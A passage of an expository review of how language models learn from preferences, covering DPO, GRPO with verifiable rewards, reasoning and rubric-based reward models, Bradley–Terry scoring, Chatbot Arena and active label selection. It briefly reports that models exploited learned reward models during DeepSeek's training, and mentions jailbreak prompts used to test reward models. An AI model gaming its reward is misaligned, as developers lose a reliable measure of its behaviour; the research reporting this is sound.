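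It is less clear how much these failures matter in practice, because most comparisons of DPO with PPO also differ in the outputs used for training. PPO trains on the model's latest outputs, while DPO normally trains on outputs generated in advance. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the algorithm from that of fresh outputs by testing DPO with both old and fresh outputs, alongside GRPO, a simplified relative of PPO. Math500 is a set of mathematics problems, and the AlpacaEval figures measure how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to a standard model's.

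| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO on outputs generated in advance | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO on fresh outputs | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Most of DPO's disadvantage disappeared once it was trained on fresh outputs. Generating new outputs only every ten steps worked nearly as well. This agrees with Anthropic's experience in 2022, but using fresh outputs loses much of what DPO had saved, since something has to judge them. Lanchantin and colleagues used a reward model for open-ended requests and a program for mathematics.

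### Rewards checked by a program

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can check the model's output, so nobody's preference is needed. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* for training that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with such a program.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, skipping the imitation stage. A program set the reward by comparing the model's final answer with the correct one in mathematics and by running tests on its code. A second reward, with the same weight, encouraged the model to put its reasoning between markers, separate from its answer.

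GRPO turns these checks into updates by comparing each answer with others to the same question. DeepSeek's program sampled 16 answers per question and gave each one the advantage

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and the reward depends only on correctness, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the four correct answers. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

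Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model learned to write longer reasoning and recheck its steps without demonstrations of either. DeepSeek's team had avoided learned reward models for these tasks after finding that models exploit them during large-scale training.

This first model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese in its reasoning, because the programmed checks didn't penalize either problem. For the released version, the team added a reward for keeping to one language. This slightly reduced performance, but they accepted the loss because people prefer readable text. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) makes the general point that developers who can check an answer must still decide what to reward, and by how much.

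### Reward models that reason

Most requests have no answer that a program can check. An ordinary reward model scores a response in a single pass, so it may miss an error that takes several steps of reasoning to find. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) instead had a language model write out its reasoning and then name the better of two responses. One version generated many of these arguments and trained the model on those that ended in the correct verdict.

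*RM-R1* (2025) trained the judge to write its own list of criteria before comparing responses to a chat request, and to solve the problem first if the request involved mathematics or code. The judge learned by imitating good examples of such reasoning, then by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. On average across three benchmarks, RM-R1 models beat much larger ones, including GPT-4o, by up to 4.9%. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trained its judges with reinforcement learning but without the examples of reasoning, and they became more accurate when they had more computing time for each verdict.

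These judges must still be trained on correct verdicts, and for open-ended requests a verdict counts as correct if it matches somebody's recorded preference. If labelers favored long answers, a judge can learn to favor them too and write a plausible justification.

### Scoring against rubrics

A *rubric* states in advance what a good response to a particular prompt should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical prompts and as many scientific ones, based on reference answers. Another model then judged whether a response met each criterion. In one version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

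reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if not. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. With one criterion of each kind, a response that misses only the important one scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. A response that misses only the essential one scores 0.66, which seems generous if the missing item was a warning to call an ambulance.

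In the other version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark that uses physicians' rubrics.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
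| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The table probably overstates the method's benefit, because training on rubrics should help on a test graded with rubrics. But rubric training also improved results on multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% relative to scoring without a rubric. The small gap between the last two rows suggests that a model can write rubrics about as well as people can if it has a good answer to work from.

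Rubrics can also supplement programmed checks, which do not assess how a model reached its answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalize false reasoning steps in mathematics. It also describes a study in which rubrics and programmed checks worked better together than either did alone.

### What people still judge

Nobody outside the leading companies knows how many human comparisons go into their latest models. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the balance between human and AI preference data is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

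DeepSeek reported training R1's helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by another of its models, DeepSeek-V3. V3 judged each pair four times with the order of the responses randomized, and the team kept only pairs with a clear winner. The team used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led the model to exploit them. These details cover one model from early 2025, and other companies' current practices may differ.

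Cost is one reason to use AI judges. According to Lambert, a small contract for human comparisons lasts about six weeks and costs around $500,000, and buyers often throw away much of the early data. The comparisons should also cover outputs from the model being trained or a closely related one, so old comparisons become less useful. Many new teams use no human data.

Models trained on AI judgments instead of human ones may not perform much worse. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, the best dataset contained about 61,000 comparisons based on a model's separate ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Training on it produced a score of 61.0, compared with 58.1 for Anthropic's human comparisons, a dataset more than twice as large. Votes from the public website Chatbot Arena gave the worst results, and training on the 2024 votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. However, some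 of the benchmarks use AI judges, which may favor models trained on AI judgments.

Besides comparing responses, people write prompts, difficult test problems, reference answers and the principles that AI judges apply. Chatbot users also supply comparisons when an application shows them two responses and asks which is better. Lambert notes that some companies may train on these choices and others only use them to evaluate models. Users know what they wanted from their own questions, while hired labelers have to guess, but users may also prefer answers that flatter them.

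## Which early ideas persisted, were reinvented or were dropped

In 1952 Bradley and Terry published a model that Zermelo had already published, apparently without knowing of his work, so a shared formula does not prove that one field learned it from another. Citations and shared authors are better evidence of influence, and they show that the paired-comparison models of 1927 to 1978 passed directly into AI. There is little or no such evidence for most of the methods that decision analysts, market researchers and AI researchers built later.

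### Chatbot Arena

Christiano and colleagues cited Bradley and Terry, Luce and Elo when they turned comparisons into rewards in 2017, and most later reward models use the same likelihood. So does Chatbot Arena, the best-known ranking of chatbots. On its website, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at over 3 million.

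The Arena team chose comparisons because different people use a rating scale differently, which is much the same reason Bradley had given food researchers. They first published Elo ratings, then switched to fitting a Bradley–Terry model because it gives better statistical estimates. A fixed language model doesn't improve or decline as a chess player does, so there is no reason to give its early results less weight, as Elo's rule does.

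Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others, which can distort the scores when no set of scores fits the votes exactly. Chiang and colleagues correct for this by dividing each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair. Their error bars remain valid even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, but in that case they show only how precisely the votes determine the best-fitting scores, which may still describe the votes badly.

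The team also proposed a rule for choosing which pairs to show. The probability of each pair is proportional to how much one more vote should shrink its error bar:

s/√n − s/√(n + 1)

where n is the number of votes so far and s measures how much they vary. If s is equal for two pairs, one with 100 votes is about 1,000 times as likely to come up as one with 10,000.

Language models can stand in for the voters, with some loss of accuracy. *JudgeArena* (2026) used them to judge 2,000 Arena battles among 20 models. The default judge's ratings differed from those based on human votes by 54 points on average, enough to make one of two equally good models appear to beat the other 58% of the time.

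Arena's votes also support the old argument for comparisons over absolute judgments. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that never changed. Voters can also say that both answers are bad, and the share who did so rose by 1.7 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, so a change in who votes can't fully explain the rise. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Chen and colleagues cite Thurstone for the idea that choosing between two answers, unlike judging one alone, doesn't require remembering a standard.

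### What a fitted score means

Among 50 models there are 1,225 pairs, each with its own probability of a win, and the Bradley–Terry model describes them all with 49 numbers. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that this restricts the probabilities. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Replacing the logistic curve doesn't remove the restriction. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, learned the curve from the data and reported better predictions for football, baseball and tennis, but still gave each team or player a single score.

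A Bradley–Terry model can fit data well without its scores measuring a preference. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model holds exactly whenever the winning and losing answers to a prompt come independently from two sources. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the winners' source is to produce it than the losers' source. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way of making training data that works like this. It takes one answer from a large model and one from a small model in the same family, and labels the large model's answer the winner without anyone comparing the two. A Bradley–Terry model can fit such data perfectly.

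Disagreement among people causes a different problem. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge is. In their example, a chatbot advises students on paying for college. Suppose 20% of its users come from poor families and gain 10 units of utility from hearing about a grant, while the other 80% lose 1 because they read about a grant they can't get. If different people's utilities can be compared, mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 on average. But 80% of comparisons go against mentioning it, so a reward model gives the mention a negative score and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

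Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if every pair is equally common in the data, the fitted scores rank the options by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others. The name comes from an old voting rule. The ranking therefore depends on how often an option beats each of the others, not only on whether it wins a majority. Here is an invented case with three answers.

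| Share of judges | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Answer A has the highest average utility, 6 compared with 1.4 for B, and 60% of judges prefer it to either B or C. But everyone prefers B to C, so B wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A only 60%. The Bradley–Terry model therefore scores B highest and predicts that only 42% of judges would choose A over B. Without C in the data, the model would score A highest. Thurstone's students produced the same kind of reversal with homicide and rape in 1927. The judges who favor A could also put it first by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, so people who know how the system works have a reason to misreport their preferences.

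Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. The usual method does recover it if the hidden variation is independent and follows the same distribution for every answer, which is plausible for careless mistakes but not for the students and the grant. They also note that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be good, since a few fanatics could otherwise dominate.

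Some researchers have stopped using scores. If answer A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time, Bradley–Terry ranks A first, although most people prefer C to A. In *Nash learning from human feedback*, published in 2024, Rémi Munos and colleagues instead train a model to predict the winner of any pair, then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This policy is the equilibrium of a game in which two players each submit an answer and try to win a judge's vote. In the example, it gives A a sixth of the time, B a sixth and C two thirds, and wins half its comparisons against each of the three. Germain Kreweras had proposed the same kind of lottery for elections in 1965.

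It is unclear how much cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) matter for chatbots, because few datasets contain enough repeated comparisons of the same answers to show whether people's preferences form lasting cycles.

### Attributes, dispersions and individual judges

In the 1970s, decision analysts scored options one attribute at a time and added up the scores. Some reward models now do the same. For HelpSteer2, a dataset Nvidia released in 2024, people rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. ArmoRM, from the same year, predicts 19 such ratings and combines them in a weighted sum, with weights that a second network chooses for each prompt. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters, averages 62.1 on three benchmarks, close to the 63.3 of a model with 340 billion.

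Most people would try a weighted sum first, so its likeness to Keeney's additive utility is weak evidence of influence. The weighted sum reappeared without the tests Keeney used to check whether adding was legitimate. Adding works only if the value of one quality doesn't depend on the others, and for harmful requests it does, since accurate instructions for making a poison are worse than inaccurate ones. ArmoRM can partly handle this by shifting weight from accuracy to safety based on the prompt.

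Rubrics that add up criteria have the same weakness, which Keeney's multiplicative form would avoid by letting one criterion change the value of another. Rubrics do avoid one mistake that the executives at Woodward-Clyde made. A criterion that an answer either meets or misses has a fixed range, so its weight has a clear meaning.

The case for reinvention is stronger with uncertain scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues give each answer a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, and fit them with the formula

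P(a beats b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

This formula is Case III of Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, from 1927. The paper mentions the Thurstone model elsewhere as an example of noisy judgment, but presents its own method as new and doesn't connect the formula to Thurstone's. Another version of the method gives each answer a probability for every point on a scale.

They tested both on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some workers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward models had no information about which quality a worker had judged. The table shows how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The cautious versions rank each answer by a score near the bottom of its range of possible scores.

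| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Probability for each point, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Caution nearly halved the failures with little loss of accuracy. But the method treats the two scores in a comparison as independent, as Thurstone did when he set the correlation r to zero. Real scores are correlated, because a judge who puts safety first marks down every risky answer. The fitted spread also doesn't show whether judges are wavering or firmly disagree with each other, a weakness Thurstone had conceded.

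At least one paper on reward modeling cites the older literature on random utility theory. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives each answer a distribution of scores and derives its model from that theory, citing a 1977 paper by the economist Charles Manski. It reports accuracy 2.9% to 7.4% higher than earlier reward models.

In the 1990s, market researchers distinguished inconsistency in one person's choices from disagreement between people by estimating part-worths for each respondent. Sriyash Poddar and colleagues did something similar for reward models in 2024. Their system uses a few of a user's choices to infer a short list of numbers describing that user, and the reward depends on that list. This is the two-level structure of hierarchical Bayes, with a neural network in place of fixed attributes. Both methods come from Bayesian statistics, so the similarity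 is as likely to be due to that shared origin as to borrowing.

Models of individual preferences need several answers from each person. Chatbot Arena had fewer than three votes per user in early 2024, but Anthropic's dataset, by Chiang and colleagues' count, has about 339,000 conversations from 143 people. That is over 2,300 per person, while a conjoint survey needs only a dozen choices from each. The usual reward model, however, is trained on the workers' pooled answers, without regard to who gave them.

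### Language models as interviewers

The elicitation programs of 1991 to 2010 could only use questions about attributes that someone had listed beforehand, whereas a language model can write questions about anything. In 2023 Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4 interview people for a few minutes about which articles they would like to read, when stealing a loaf of bread is ethical, or what rules a valid email address should follow. GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up borderline cases for the person to judge. It then used the transcript to predict the person's decisions on new cases.

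The interviews often led to better predictions than people's own written instructions or labelled examples. People also found the interviews less work than writing instructions, and said that the questions raised points they hadn't thought of. Decision analysts had made the same claim for their interviews. Unlike the older programs, however, GPT-4 had no explicit estimate of its remaining uncertainty, so it couldn't calculate which question was worth asking or when to stop.

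In 2024, several of the same researchers, in a project led by Kunal Handa, returned to calculating which question to ask. The main limitation of the older programs was that people had to specify the features by hand. Here, a language model proposes the features that might matter, such as an article's topic or length. Like the older programs, this one keeps a probability distribution over how much the user cares about each feature and picks the comparison that should reduce uncertainty most. The language model then puts that comparison into words. In a study of news recommendations, this worked better than either a language model or the Bayesian method alone.

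### Questions about risk

Labelers for reward models don't answer questions about gambles, which were decision analysts' main tool for measuring utility. Such questions aren't needed to find out which of two poems someone prefers, but they are relevant when an assistant has to decide whether to answer a question it isn't sure about. Suppose a user gives a correct answer a utility of 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" some value u. If "I don't know" is as good as an answer with a 70% chance of being right, u is 0.7, and the assistant should answer only when it is more than 70% sure. Ranking the three responses wouldn't reveal u, because the ranking would be the same whether u was 0.1 or 0.9.

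Researchers have returned to using lotteries, now to study the preferences of language models themselves. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety had language models choose among outcomes and lotteries, and fitted Thurstone's model to the choices. Larger language models came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility.

Researchers also rarely test whether a person's preferences have the form their model assumes. Keeney changed the utility function if a client's answers failed an independence test. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead proposes training people, and designing the questions, so that their answers fit the model the algorithm assumes. Changing the question without training people had significant effects for only some models and settings. The approach is meant for robots and other tasks with many steps. For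 chatbots, a whole answer counts as one step, so most of the competing models of preference are equivalent.

### Asking the same person twice

Mosteller and Nogee offered the same bets many times, and the Stanford experimenters measured some subjects again weeks later. Most datasets for training language models contain no such repeats. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found two datasets that at least include people's ratings of very similar items.

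In PRISM, a set of conversations rated on a scale up to 100, the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges (20%). One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 points on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful requests are, 17% of the ratings of requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help disabling a reactor's safety controls and 0 to another request for much the same thing.

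Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, and that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of this may be an artifact, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Both datasets consist of ratings, and comparisons may be more reliable. The paper does cite Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 experiment and Slovic's later argument that people construct their preferences, so this research has belatedly reached AI through citation.

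People's comparisons can also shift with what they have seen the agent do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to choose between pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car, one showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving, both legal. Some people had first watched the car drive well and others had watched it crash. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from people who had watched nothing, and over 40% of participants failed the quality checks. Still, choosing caution after seeing the crash is reasonable, because teaching a car to drive fast is riskier if it makes mistakes.

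The wording of the standard question may also matter. Psychologists have found that people look for good features when they choose which of two vacations to take, and for bad ones when they choose which to cancel. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) suggests that always asking which answer is better may make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers, where harm has to be detected. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the best–worst questions Louviere introduced in the late 1980s would collect both kinds of judgment cheaply.

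Order effects are easiest to measure in model judges, because researchers can rerun the same comparison with the answers swapped. When Lianmin Zheng and colleagues did this in 2023 with pairs of similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for only 65% of them. Researchers usually correct for this by judging each pair in both orders or randomizing the order, which cancels the bias on average but doesn't make the verdict on a close pair more reliable.

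### Choosing which pairs to label

Earlier researchers had hoped to save people's time by choosing the most informative questions, but recent experiments with language models have produced conflicting results on whether careful selection is worth the extra work. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters by DPO on fresh outputs. Their method selected the prompts for which the model's answers varied most, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implied reward. It did no better than random pairs in head-to-head judgments, and each round took about 20 times as long. However, it protected one weak model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs.

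Oh and colleagues credit the result to pretraining. A model that has already learned most of what it needs can learn the rest from almost any sample of its own outputs. But they tested only one selection method, and the variety of a model's answers doesn't measure uncertainty about people's preferences.

Melikidze and colleagues, by contrast, found that active selection helped. For each prompt, 30 different language models wrote an answer, which gives 435 possible pairs. Several small networks predicted each answer's reward, and the spread of their predictions measured the uncertainty. With the best selection rules, datasets as little as one sixth the size matched or beat those built without active selection.

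Newer rules for choosing which answers people compare, such as DeltaUCB, would have surprised earlier researchers. Suppose two answers have predicted rewards of 2 and 0, and two others both have 1, with each prediction uncertain by plus or minus 1. A classical rule would select the equal pair, because the result of that comparison is hardest to predict. DeltaUCB selects the unequal pair, because it has the largest plausible difference in reward. This comparison provides less information about people's preferences, but a clear contrast between a good answer and a bad one apparently makes better training data.

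The two studies probably got different results partly because one compared answers from a single model and the other compared 30 models. A single model's answers to a prompt tend to be similar, so it matters little which pair the program picks, whereas the 30 models differ a lot. Both studies used language models as judges, so neither shows how much human labor would be saved by having a program pick the pairs.

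Schools still use a method close to the classical one to choose which essays to compare. Teachers who grade by comparing essays in pairs can use software that selects the next pair. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) traces grading by comparison to Thurstone and describes a program that keeps a probability distribution over the essays' scores and picks pairs that should improve the ranking. It also cites researcher Tom Bramley's warning that adaptive pairing can make grades look more reliable than they are.

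### Why the older methods disappeared

Some early ideas were lost because the literatures were separate. Lambert and colleagues observe that papers on RLHF rarely mention inverse reinforcement learning, although the two are closely related, and attribute this to RLHF's development through engineering. Question selection, however, declined even though researchers knew about it. Those who trained Atari agents on comparisons had tried it and found the results disappointing.

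Choosing questions carefully probably became less important because labels became cheaper and models came with pretrained features. When each question took up a patient's time and a program started with no information about what patients cared about, it made sense to spend hours of computing on choosing a good question. A pretrained model already represents most of the relevant distinctions, and another model can label thousands of pairs at little cost. Careful selection may still help where labels must come from scarce experts.

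Scale is also a fair reason not to interview labelers for days, but it doesn't explain why so few datasets include repeated questions, because large projects can afford them most easily. Repeating 2% of the questions in a $500,000 labeling contract would add about $10,000, and recording an ID for each worker would cost almost nothing. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that full checks are expensive, but argue that even a small set of repeats would help.

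The best argument for the simpler methods is that users prefer assistants trained with them to raw language models. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that many comparisons involve clear differences in quality, and that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent answers would improve a reward model.

That seems right for requests to fix a spreadsheet or summarize an article, where a few contradictory labels do little damage. It is less convincing for judgments about harm, politics or how much risk to take, because people disagree more about these and their answers may depend more on the wording. Collecting more comparisons of the usual kind can't show whether people disagree with each other or are each undecided, or how strongly the minority feels. Repeating questions, recording who answered and occasionally asking about a gamble would supply some of that information.
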